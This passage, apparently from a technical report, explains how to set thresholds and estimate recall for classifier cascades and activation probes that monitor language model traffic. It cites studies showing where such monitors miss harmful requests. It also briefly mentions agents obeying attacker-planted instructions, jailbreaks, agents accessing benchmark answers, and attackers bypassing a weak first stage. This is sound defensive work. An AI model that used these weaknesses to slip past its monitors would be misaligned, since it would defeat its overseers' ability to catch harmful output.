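A team can instead choose the threshold so that the FPR very probably stays within budget. The simplest way is to score n benign exchanges that were not used to train the detector (a calibration set), set the threshold at the highest score, and flag only exchanges that score above it.

To see why this works, let t be the score that exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. The true FPR is above α only if the threshold falls below t, and the threshold is the highest calibration score, so all n scores must fall below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α. If the scores are independent,

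P(true FPR > α) = (1 − α)ⁿ

If the threshold is set at the highest of n benign scores, the chance that its true FPR exceeds the budget α is at most 5% once n reaches ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α), which is 299 benign cases for an FPR of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. The rule of three gives the same sample sizes for a threshold fixed in advance, but here the same data are used to set the threshold and to certify it. With a smaller sample, no score can be certified as a threshold that meets the budget, because the highest score is already the most conservative choice, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes.

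This caution lowers recall. With 2,995 cases, the median true FPR is 0.023%, where the monitor's recall is 50%, compared with 66% at an FPR of exactly 0.1%. The threshold also varies a lot between samples because it depends on a single extreme score. In 95% of samples, recall would be between 21% and 68%.

With more benign cases, a team can use a lower-ranked score and keep the same guarantee. If the threshold is the r-th highest of n scores, then r − 1 calibration cases score above it, and Tong and colleagues' bound is

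P(true FPR > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The team takes the largest r that keeps this sum at or below 5%. For a budget of 0.1% the results are:

| Benign cases | Cases allowed above the threshold | Median true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.023% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.047% | 58% |
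| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 64% |
| Unlimited | – | 0.1% | 66% |

Benign traffic is cheap, so most deployers can afford the third row if they can score and check that many cases.

This approach belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimizes the miss rate while keeping the FPR under a fixed limit. The FPR guarantee holds even for a badly trained detector, though such a detector will catch little. *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends the method to several ordered classes, such as degrees of severity, and sets the thresholds one after another with a separate guarantee for each class's error. A cascade needs a different method because several thresholds affect the single error being controlled.

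Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two guarantees for monitors that read a language model's output as it appears. One is the high-probability kind just described. The other, conformal risk control, keeps only the average FPR within budget, where the average is over all the calibration samples that a team might have drawn. For k false alarms among n benign calibration cases, it requires

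(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 10,000 benign cases and a budget of 0.1%, the average guarantee allows nine false alarms where the stricter guarantee allows four, and on the bell curves it brings typical recall back to about 66%. But about 46% of thresholds set this way have a true FPR above 0.1%. The average guarantee suits a deployer who can accept a somewhat larger review bill in some months, while the stricter one suits a deployer with a hard limit. The average guarantee also caught more of the unsafe outputs in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, but one of those experiments used tolerances from 5% to 50%, so it did not test either method at 0.1%.

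A monitor whose scores take only a few values, such as a language model that rates exchanges from 1 to 10, will give many exchanges the same score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that the false-positive guarantee still holds when scores tie, as long as the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold. But if more benign calibration cases score 10 than the guarantee allows above the threshold, the threshold is 10 and the monitor flags nothing.

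When the benign sample is too small to certify the target FPR, Gao's procedure sets the threshold at infinity. He points out that the resulting FPR is zero only because the monitor no longer flags anything. This happened in one of his four test settings, which had 23 independent benign units for calibration, while certifying even a 10% FPR takes 29.

### Clustered traffic

These guarantees count independent cases, but one user's false alarms tend to come together, so 10,000 exchanges from 1,000 users carry less information than 10,000 exchanges from different people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

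design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of exchanges per user and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 10,000 exchanges are worth about 2,700 independent ones. An observed FPR of 0.1% then has an interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.31%, and the corresponding recalls on the bell curves run from 47% to 78%.

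Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested this correction by simulation, using texts grouped by author and a classifier that was about 90% accurate. She replaces n with the effective sample size in a standard confidence interval. When there are few authors, she also multiplies the effective sample size by (z / t)², where z is 1.96 and t is the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with one fewer degrees of freedom than there are authors. With 20 authors of about 30 texts each, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time without the extra factor and 94.7% with it. A service with 1,000 users in its calibration set can ignore this factor.

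The correlation ρ is harder to estimate, because a sample with ten false alarms gives only a rough idea of how strongly they cluster. When people contribute different numbers of texts, Anglin suggests using the average number per person as m, but if a few users send much of the traffic, using the average understates the design effect.

An analyst can avoid the formula by bootstrapping, which means drawing users at random with replacement, drawing exchanges from each of them in the same way, recalculating the FPR, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much it varies. In the simulation with 20 authors, a version of this two-level bootstrap achieved 94.7% coverage, and a version that resampled only authors achieved 91.7%. In both versions, Anglin added one imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling. This small correction matters a great deal at low FPRs, because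 without it a sample with no false alarms produces only resamples with no false alarms, and the interval has zero width. Anglin did not test rates anywhere near 0.1%, so her coverage figures may not apply there.

Correcting for the design effect does not make the threshold guarantee exact for clustered data, because the correction only adjusts a variance and the order-statistic argument holds only for independent scores. A team that wants the exact guarantee can draw one exchange at random from each user. The 1,000 users then provide 1,000 independent cases, enough to certify an FPR of 0.3%. This FPR weights all users equally, so the FPR over all traffic will be higher if heavy users set off more false alarms per exchange than light users.

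### Calibration data that differs from production

A certified threshold holds for traffic drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. Small shifts in benign scores matter at low FPRs because the threshold is far out in the tail. On the bell curves, an FPR of 0.1% becomes 0.19% if every benign score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, and 0.05% if every score falls by the same amount. Shifts of about this size occur in practice. Thresholds that Anthropic set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic.

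In Gao's study, the shift between calibration and test data raised the FPR. After an AI agent read an instruction planted by an attacker, the monitor used the agent's activations to predict whether it would obey. The calibration set had 100 cases with at least one safe attempt, and the threshold gave 95% confidence that the FPR was below 8.9%. On 75 test cases from different user tasks, the monitor raised 14 false alarms, an FPR of 18.7%. If the two sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so chance is a poor explanation.

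Kramár and colleagues kept several kinds of benign data separate, including ordinary requests unrelated to hacking, legitimate requests that resemble an attack, and very long inputs. The long inputs appeared only in the test set. One type of probe from earlier work raised too many false alarms on them, which a single false-positive rate pooled over short inputs would not have revealed.

A shift in the mix of users has the same effect as a shift in scores. An overall FPR of 0.1% may be an average over many users whom the monitor never wrongly flags and a few, such as microbiologists, whom it wrongly flags all the time. If the second group grows, the overall FPR rises even if nobody changes their behaviour. In Gao's data, one monitor had an FPR of 2.7% over all cases and 14% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, though this comes from only two false alarms.

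Live traffic is the most representative source of calibration data, but some of it is harmful. A sample of 10,000 exchanges at a prevalence of 0.1% contains about ten harmful ones, many of them with high scores. If the team treats the whole sample as benign and allows four cases above the threshold, the harmful cases raise the threshold. The false-positive rate stays within budget, but the monitor's recall drops from 58% to about 39%. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for mislabelled cases by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold, and shows that the chance of exceeding the budget stays close to its target in large samples.

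A more direct remedy is to have people read the highest-scoring cases and remove the harmful ones, since only the top of the ranking affects the threshold. They need to avoid both leaving harmful cases in and removing benign ones. Every benign case they remove by mistake lowers the threshold and raises the true FPR above the guaranteed level.

Traffic also changes after launch, and a probe's scores can change whenever the developer updates the model whose activations it uses. A change in the flag rate is an early warning that the FPR may have shifted. A service with 10 million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.1% should produce about 10,000 flags a day, give or take about 200 if the flags are independent and more if they cluster, so a doubling of the FPR would be obvious within hours. A wave of attacks can also raise the flag rate, so someone has to look at a sample of the new flags to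 tell whether the cause is attacks or a change in benign traffic.

Each recalibration adds another chance of setting a threshold that exceeds the false-positive budget. If a team certifies a new threshold every month, each time on fresh data with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve thresholds exceeds the budget is up to 46%. Gao therefore warns that his guarantee covers one calibration, not a series of redeployments.

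### Two thresholds under one budget

A screen-and-escalate cascade has a first-stage threshold t₁ and a second-stage threshold t₂, and many pairs of values give the same end-to-end FPR. Raising t₁ makes the first stage miss more harmful cases, but it also screens out more benign ones, so the team can lower t₂ and catch more of the harmful cases that reach the second stage.

Suppose the second stage has the scores used above, the first stage is weaker, with harmful scores centred on 2.5, and the stages' scores are independent within each class. For an end-to-end FPR of 0.1%:

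| Benign cases escalated | FPR allowed at the second stage | First-stage recall | Second-stage recall | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (second stage alone) | 0.1% | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 99% | 73% | 73% |
| 15% | 0.67% | 93% | 85% | 79% |
| 5% | 2% | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| 1% | 10% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

The best pair escalates about 15% of benign traffic and beats the second stage alone by 13 points. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a smaller gain with real detectors, where some cascades slightly outperformed the second-stage model alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let the first stage remove many more false alarms than true detections. If the stages' false alarms overlap completely, the gain disappears. They also caution that an attacker who can reliably get past the weaker first stage would eliminate the gain.

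Compute limits may rule out the best pair of thresholds. If the deployer can escalate only 5% of traffic, t₁ is fixed and the team chooses only t₂. It can certify the whole cascade with the order-statistic method by giving each benign case a single pipeline score. This is the second-stage score if the case escalates and minus infinity if it doesn't. With 2,995 benign cases, about 150 escalate, and setting t₂ at the highest of their second-stage scores certifies an end-to-end FPR of 0.1%. The second-stage model has to run on only those 150 cases. The same method works for a cascade that averages the two stages' scores, with the average replacing the second-stage score.

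A cascade has no second-stage score on which to set a threshold if that stage answers only yes or no, like the prompted Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues used. The team running the cascade can then reduce the language model's false alarms only by sending it fewer cases or changing the prompt.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a simpler method for one of their cascades. They set t₂ so that the second stage, run alone, flagged 0.1% of the public chats, then set t₁ low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks. The complete cascade can't flag more of those chats than the second stage does alone, so they could choose any t₁ without exceeding the 0.1% limit. The drawback is that the cascade's false-positive rate falls below the limit if the first stage screens out any of the second stage's false alarms.

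A team that searches over both thresholds on one calibration set has to correct for the number of pairs it tries, because the more it tries, the more likely it is that one looks safe by luck. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of pairs. With 10,000 benign cases and a false-positive limit of 0.1%, a single pair can raise up to four false alarms and still pass, but if the team tries 100 pairs, each can raise only one. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes the same problem for a system that decides which intensive care alarms to silence. With a fine grid of candidate policies, the researchers could certify a policy in only 1 of 15 splits of the data. When they first used separate data to choose which candidates to consider, they could certify a policy in 8 of the 15.

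Tuning on the test set also inflates the recall. If a team tries 20 pairs that all have a true recall of 85%, each on its own 100 harmful examples, the best result will be about 91% on average. In practice, all the pairs run on the same examples, so their results are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but the bias is still upward. Fitting the detectors, setting the thresholds and measuring the recall on three separate sets of data avoids this bias. Kramár and colleagues also drew the data for setting thresholds from a different distribution than the test data, so their results include some of the loss a deployer would see when traffic changes.

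Training and test sets kept in separate files can still share cases. Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. The overlap made little difference there. At a 5% budget, his combined monitor caught 71% of the positives among the unseen requests and 72% over the whole test set.

### Summaries of performance at low FPRs

AUROC is a bad single number for comparing detectors at these rates. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 over the agent's individual attempts, but at a threshold set for a 5% FPR, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC was calculated over attempts, while detections were counted over cases of up to ten attempts each.

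Recall at the deployer's own FPR directly measures what the deployer wants to know. *PSA*, an online post about classifiers that detect misaligned behaviour in AI systems, recommends reporting recall at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale. However, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered recall at a single FPR too noisy for comparing detectors, and the interval from 58% to 72% above illustrates that noise.

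The alternatives average recall over a range of FPRs. If R(f) is the recall at FPR f, then

partial AUC = (1 / b) ∫ R(f) df, for f from 0 to b

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b / a)) ∫ R(f) df / f, for f from a to b

The partial AUC and the log-space AUROC are each divided here by the width of the integration range, which makes each an average recall. When the upper limit b is 10%, FPRs below 1% get a tenth of the weight in the partial AUC. They get half the weight in the log-space AUROC that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, where the lower limit a is 0.1%.

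The measures can rank the same detectors differently. Detector A is the monitor whose harmful scores centre on 3.5. Detector B has the same benign scores, but its harmful scores centre on 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so it gives some harmful cases very high scores and others scores as low as those of benign cases.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.993 | 0.968 |
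| Partial AUC, 0 to 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 86% | 86% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 88% | 86% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 66% | 78% |

A deployer with a false-positive budget of 0.1% should choose B, although B comes out ahead only in the last row. Log-space AUROC comes closest of the averages, with a tie, but its range does not include the 0.05% rate at which some pipelines have to run.

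Training for the wrong measure can also reduce recall. Gao retrained one monitor to maximize partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at a threshold certified for 10% rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at 5% had a recall of 57%, compared with 72% for the original monitor. He had already seen the test results when he ran these experiments, and he treats the experiments as exploratory.

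Log-space AUROC is reasonable for choosing between designs during development, when the differences are small and the benign set is limited. It smooths out less noise than its range suggests, because with 10,000 benign cases, half of the average covers FPRs below 1%, and that half depends on the hundred highest benign scores. For a cascade that is about to go live, the useful figures are recall at the certified thresholds and the FPR those thresholds produce on fresh benign traffic.

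## Estimating the recall of the whole cascade from labelled harmful examples

A team can estimate a cascade's recall by fixing its thresholds, running labelled harmful examples through it, and calculating the fraction it flags. The estimate can depend as much on which harmful examples the team includes as on how well the cascade works.

### Attempts, answers and completed harms

A team can calculate a cascade's recall over all harmful requests, over the requests that the model answered, or over the answers that helped someone do harm. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests, of which the model refuses 800 and answers 200. If the cascade flags 760 of the refused requests and 100 of the answered ones, its recall is 86% over all requests but 50% over answered requests.

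Attempts are the right denominator for a deployer who wants to find and ban people who keep trying. For a deployer who wants to stop harmful answers, flagging a refused request adds little, and the important number is the 100 attempts that the model answered and the cascade missed. The denominator also has to match what the monitor is meant to flag. A classifier trained to flag harmful replies should not flag a refusal, but recall calculated over attempts would count that as a miss. Completed harms matter most, but deployers rarely see them, so researchers usually grade whether the answer would have helped someone intending harm.

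Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much the choice matters. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to reword each one in indirect, direct and blunt versions that asked for the same thing. The target model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, replied eight times to each version, and Karne counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

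Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Four were text classifiers and two were activation probes. The seventh, Latent Guard, compared the model's activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts.

| Monitor | Recall, all blunt requests | Recall, all indirect requests | Recall, indirect and refused | Recall, indirect and answered |
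|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 99% | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 44% | 66% | 24% |

The monitors caught refused indirect requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Which monitor looks best also depends on the requests used to measure recall, since gpt-oss-safeguard ranks last on blunt requests and first on indirect requests that the model answered.

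Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. The model refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording, and two automated graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of them. This makes it less likely that the answered requests were just milder ones that deserved an answer. Recall pooled over the four text classifiers was also higher on refused requests than on answered ones in all eight categories of harm.

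These monitors read only the request. The gap may be smaller for a second stage that also reads the reply, since the reply contains the harmful answer, but Karne did not test such a stage or a serial cascade. Recall on answered requests also depends on the monitored model. With Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests, the text classifiers' ratios ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. A team that uses answered requests as the denominator has to measure recall again whenever it changes the model.

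### Testing the stages together or apart

Suppose a team has n harmful cases, the first stage escalates n₁ of them, and the second stage flags n₂ of those. Running every case through the complete pipeline gives the estimate

R = n₂ / n

The team could instead calculate a recall for each stage, testing the second stage only on the cases that the first stage passed on, and multiply:

R = (n₁ / n) × (n₂ / n₁) = n₂ / n

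The n₁ cancels, so the two estimates are identical on any sample. With more stages, each intermediate count cancels too. Like the chain rule, this holds no matter how the stages' errors overlap. The confidence interval is the binomial interval for n₂ flags in n cases. In the worked example, both calculations give 855 / 1,000, and the second also shows how many cases each stage missed.

The estimates agree only if both use the same verdicts, and some detectors give different verdicts on different runs. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict between runs on 17% to 25% of Karne's requests, so Karne took a majority vote of three.

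A team can also test the second stage on a random sample of the escalated cases, and may have to when the second stage is a person. If reviewers look at 200 of the 950 escalated cases and flag 180, the estimate is still 95% × 90% = 85.5%. Its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 2.1 points, compared with 1.1 points for reviewing all 950.

Dependence between the stages' errors biases a product of recalls from separate test sets, but a mismatch between those sets can do more damage. Suppose half of all harmful traffic is plainly worded and half consists of jailbreaks, and the stages perform as follows:

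| | First-stage recall | Second-stage recall on escalated cases | Cascade recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Equal mix | 84.5% | 82.3% | 69.5% |

If the team tests the first stage on the right mix but takes the second stage's 98% from a benchmark of plain requests, it estimates the cascade's recall as 84.5% × 98% = 82.8%, which is 13 points too high.

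Mismatched thresholds can cause an error in the opposite direction. On the bell curves used earlier for setting thresholds, the second stage has a recall of 66% when it must meet an FPR of 0.1% alone. In a cascade that escalates 15% of benign traffic, it can use a lower threshold and catch 85%. Multiplying the first stage's 93% by the second stage's standalone 66% gives 61%, but the cascade's recall is 79%.

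### Sampling error in a product

When the stage recalls do come from separate samples, and each is the right conditional recall, their relative errors add up:

(SE of R / R)² ≈ Σ (1 − rᵢ) / (nᵢ × rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the recall of stage i and nᵢ is the number of harmful cases in its test. With recalls of 95% and 90%, each measured on 500 cases, the standard error of the 85.5% product is 1.5 points. Running 500 cases through the whole cascade gives 1.6 points. Separate testing therefore needs about twice as many labelled cases for the same precision.

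This approximation fails when a stage misses none of the labelled harmful examples, because that stage then contributes no error. In that case, a team needs a bound instead.

### What clean results support

Suppose each of three stages catches all 300 of its own test cases. By the rule of three, each stage's miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The simplest way to combine these bounds is to add the miss rates and add the chances of error, which gives a miss rate of at most 3% for the cascade with at least 85% confidence. To guarantee 95% confidence for the cascade, each stage's bound has to hold with higher confidence, which raises the total to about 4%. If the complete cascade is tested on 300 cases and catches them all, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

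Adding the bounds throws away information, however. If the cascade's recall is R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃, the chance that all three tests come out clean is

r₁³⁰⁰ × r₂³⁰⁰ × r₃³⁰⁰ = R³⁰⁰

which is also the chance of 300 clean end-to-end cases. If R were below 99%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the three separate tests also support a miss rate of 1% at 95%. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives the general version for engineers who test a system's components separately. When every test succeeds, the lower limit on reliability is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error and n is the size of the smallest test. With six and eight successes for two components and 90% confidence, the limit is 68%, while the method that bounds each component separately gives 42%.

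The 1% bound holds if each stage is tested on cases like those that reach it. It also holds, to within 0.01 percentage points, if all three stages are tested on random samples of the same harmful population, however much their misses overlap. It fails if the populations differ, as with the plain requests and jailbreaks above. Testing the stages separately also takes 900 labelled cases to reach the bound that 300 end-to-end cases provide.

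Once a stage misses something, the simple formula no longer applies. A computer must then search for the lowest system recall compatible with the results, using a ranking of possible results chosen in advance. Li warns that stopping the search early gives a lower limit that is too high. In the example with six and eight successes, an incomplete search could return 72.25%, and reporting that figure would reduce the real confidence from 90% to below 89%.

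Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a clean result is misleading. Kaur's false-certification probability is (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula behind the rule of three, where p is the rate of harm. It applies to a cascade if p is its miss rate:

| True miss rate | 250 cases | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
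| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The 520-case column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, has a false-certification probability of 73% at a rate of 0.1%. The largest of the eight evaluation sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, fewer than the 2,995 needed to bring the probability below 5% at that rate.

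Kaur argues that clean results still have some value. A clean run of 520 cases multiplies the odds of a 0.5% miss rate over a 1% miss rate by about 14, but it multiplies the odds of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3. For most cascades the 1% row is the relevant one, because a recall above 99% would be exceptional at an FPR of 0.05%. A cascade with a recall of 85.5% would catch 50 independent cases in a row about once in 2,500 tests, so a team that sees a clean run should first check whether its examples were too easy.

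Readers can make these calculations only if developers publish the counts. In nine public documents from frontier model developers, Kaur found just one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

### How many harmful cases a useful estimate needs

To estimate a recall R to within h at 95% confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / h²

independent harmful cases. Here h is a proportion, so two points is 0.02.

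| True recall | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 85% | 196 | 1,225 | 4,898 |
| 66% | 345 | 2,155 | 8,621 |

The figure of 73 cases is rough because the formula uses the normal approximation, which is poor when the expected number of misses is this small (fewer than four). Even with 456 cases and 23 misses, the exact interval is lopsided around the estimated recall of 95%, running from about 92.5% to 96.8%.

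Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with rare positives in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, where they used language models as scanners to find flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an agent getting access to the answers. To show that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a flaw, they calculated that they would need about 75 transcripts marked clean by human graders who catch 80% of flaws, or 120 marked clean by a scanner that catches half. Measuring the scanner's recall was harder. They aimed for 100 verified positives, which they say would be enough to estimate a recall of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points, though the approximation they use gives 7 points.

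Finding 100 positives means reading about 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, and about a million at the worked example's 0.01%. Mohl and colleagues missed their target even though they picked transcripts that the scanners had flagged. Their test set had between 10 and 62 positives for each type of flaw. For tool failures, which had 10 positives, one scanner's estimated recall was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

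### Adding the uncertainty in the threshold

At a recall of 66%, 500 harmful cases give a standard error of 2.1 points, or about 4 points either way at 95% confidence. If the team set its threshold so that ten of 10,000 benign cases scored above it, the uncertainty in the threshold alone can move recall by about 7 points either way. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

(SE of R)² ≈ R(1 − R) / n_h + s² × α(1 − α) / n_b

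where n_h and n_b are the numbers of harmful and benign cases, α is the target FPR and s is the slope of the ROC curve at α. On the bell curves the slope at an FPR of 0.1% is about 109, so an error of 0.01 points in the FPR changes recall by about 1.1 points.

| Harmful cases | Benign cases | SE from harmful sample | SE from threshold | 95% margin, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,000 | 2.1 points | 3.4 points | ±7.9 points |
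| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.7 points | 3.4 points | ±6.9 points |
| 500 | 100,000 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | ±4.7 points |

Collecting ten times as many benign cases would narrow the interval by 40% and would be far easier than collecting that many more harmful cases, which would barely narrow it.

These margins apply to recall at an FPR of exactly 0.1%, which a team needs to compare detectors. A team that only wants the recall of a cascade running at fixed thresholds can leave out the threshold term. It should then report the recall to within 4 points, with a separate interval for the FPR.

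A cascade has several thresholds and no simple formula for the slope, so it is easier to bootstrap the benign and harmful samples together. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference*, do this for medical tests. They resample the two groups independently, repeat the whole estimation on each pair of resamples, and take percentiles of the results. For a cascade the steps are:

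1. Draw a benign sample and a harmful sample at random with replacement, each the same size as the original, and keep each case's scores from all stages together.
2. Set every threshold again on the new benign sample, with the same rule as before.
3. Calculate the share of the new harmful sample that the cascade flags at those thresholds.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recalls.

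Keeping each case's scores together preserves the dependence between stages. Step 2 accounts for the threshold error, and skipping it makes the interval for recall at a target FPR too narrow. Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they estimated one model parameter once and held it fixed in every resample. Their intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

*A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) notes that one joint bootstrap interval, which Zhou and Qin proposed in 2005, performs poorly at recalls of 95% or more when samples are small. The joint bootstrap also fails if the threshold is the single highest benign score, because about 63% of resamples contain that score and so reproduce the same threshold.

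Resampling also cannot reveal that the benign sample came from the wrong traffic. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, Qwen3Guard missed 245 at an FPR of 1%. It missed 330 when Karne set the thresholds on a different public collection of chats at the same FPR. Its recall fell from 29% to 4%, a far larger change than the sampling error in either estimate.

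### Where the harmful examples come from

Real harmful cases are scarce, so teams often create synthetic ones. Mohl and colleagues created agent transcripts with deliberate flaws while developing their two scanners. When they instructed the agent to reveal that it had the answers, the scanners flagged almost every case, but they caught 47% and 53% of natural flaws of the same type. Staging a situation also doesn't guarantee a positive example, because many agents that had the answers still solved the task honestly. Mohl and colleagues therefore excluded all synthetic cases from their recall figures.

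Synthetic sets can also lack the most dangerous material. Karne dropped 29 of its 714 initial requests because the model refused to write new versions of them. Most of those 29 were about biology, so the final recall figures describe biological misuse less well than other kinds.

A team can avoid synthetic examples by using real cases its monitor has already flagged, but that inflates recall. For one type of flaw in Mohl and colleagues' test set, a scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 positives that human graders verified, an apparent recall of 70%. But the graders checked a much larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged. After the researchers weighted each transcript by how unlikely it was to be selected, the estimated recall fell to 25%.

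The design effect only approximately corrects the size of a test set that contains near-duplicates. If 300 clean cases consist of 12 requests with 25 rewordings each, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the correction reduces the effective number of cases to 88. Kaur instead recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the miss rate vary between groups. The beta-binomial upper bound on the miss rate is 2.0%, twice the bound for 300 independent cases. Karne's bootstrap resampled whole requests instead of individual wordings to account for the same correlation.

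Repeated replies to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five replies to each prompt, so the result gives a rate per prompt, with an exact interval from 0.3% to 3.1%, but not the rate per reply.

### Wrong labels

If only a share π of the cases labelled harmful really are, the measured recall is

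R_measured = π × R + (1 − π) × FPR

This follows from the mixture formula that Chang and colleagues use for medical tests with an imperfect reference. At an FPR of 0.05%, the last term is negligible, so measured recall is about π times true recall, where π is the fraction of examples labelled harmful that are actually harmful. If 5% of those labels are wrong, a cascade with 90% recall appears to have 85.5%. A team that knows π can divide measured recall by it to estimate true recall.

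The correction assumes that labelling errors and cascade errors are independent, which is doubtful when a language model supplies the labels. Suppose a labelling model correctly labels 800 of 1,000 harmful cases, and the cascade flags 760 of those but only 95 of the 200 that the labelling model missed. The measured recall is 95%, but the true recall is 85.5%. Every case labelled harmful is harmful, so π is 1 and dividing by it leaves the estimate at 95%.

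People can check a sample of the automated judge's labels. In Karne's study, two annotators labelled 300 replies and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but their kappas with the judge were only 0.60 and 0.63. In most disagreements, the judge considered the reply evasive and the annotators considered it harmful help, so the judge had undercounted the requests that the model answered.

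### Averages that hide a missing category

Suppose a test set has ten categories of harm with 50 cases each. A cascade that catches 95% of the cases in nine categories and none in the tenth has an overall recall of 85.5%, the same as one that catches 85.5% of every category. If the tenth category makes up only 10 of the 500 cases, missing it lowers overall recall by about two points, which is within the sampling error.

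Averaging over wordings can hide a failure in the same way. Llama Guard 3's recall on Karne's requests averages 62% over the three wordings, but ranges from 94% on blunt requests to 15% on indirect ones.

The overall recall also depends on how common each category is in the test set. If w_c is a category's share of harmful traffic and R_c is the cascade's recall on it, the recall in deployment is Σ w_c × R_c. A team that doesn't know the shares can report the recall for each category separately, or the lowest recall.

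Small categories make those separate figures uncertain. Llama Guard 3 caught none of the 21 indirect requests about computer intrusion that the model answered. This is only weak evidence of a blind spot specific to computer intrusion, because its recall on all answered indirect requests was 4%, and at that rate it would miss all 21 about 42% of the time. If a cascade catches all 50 cases in each of ten categories, and the team wants 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, each category's miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, compared with 6% if the team were bounding only one category.

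## What tests of complete cascades on fixed datasets have found

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 put an activation probe in front of a language model and scored the pair on a fixed set of examples. Each summarizes the cascade's performance as a single average over several error rates or several false-positive rates (FPRs). A deployer can't tell from that average what share of harmful cases the cascade would catch at an FPR of 0.1%. OpenAI has published recall figures for a two-stage monitor it runs in its products, but for each stage separately.

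### Anthropic's cheap first stages

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested detectors of prompts used to seek help with biological weapons. The detectors read the prompt but not the model's reply. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, and some of the alterations did not appear in the training data. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, testers who had tried to defeat earlier safeguards.

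The researchers kept a red-team prompt only if a classifier judged that the model had answered it harmfully. This makes the prompts more relevant than failed attempts would be, but the test omits any prompt whose harmful answer the classifier missed. The total of 6,500 also overstates the amount of evidence, because the altered versions of one question are not independent.

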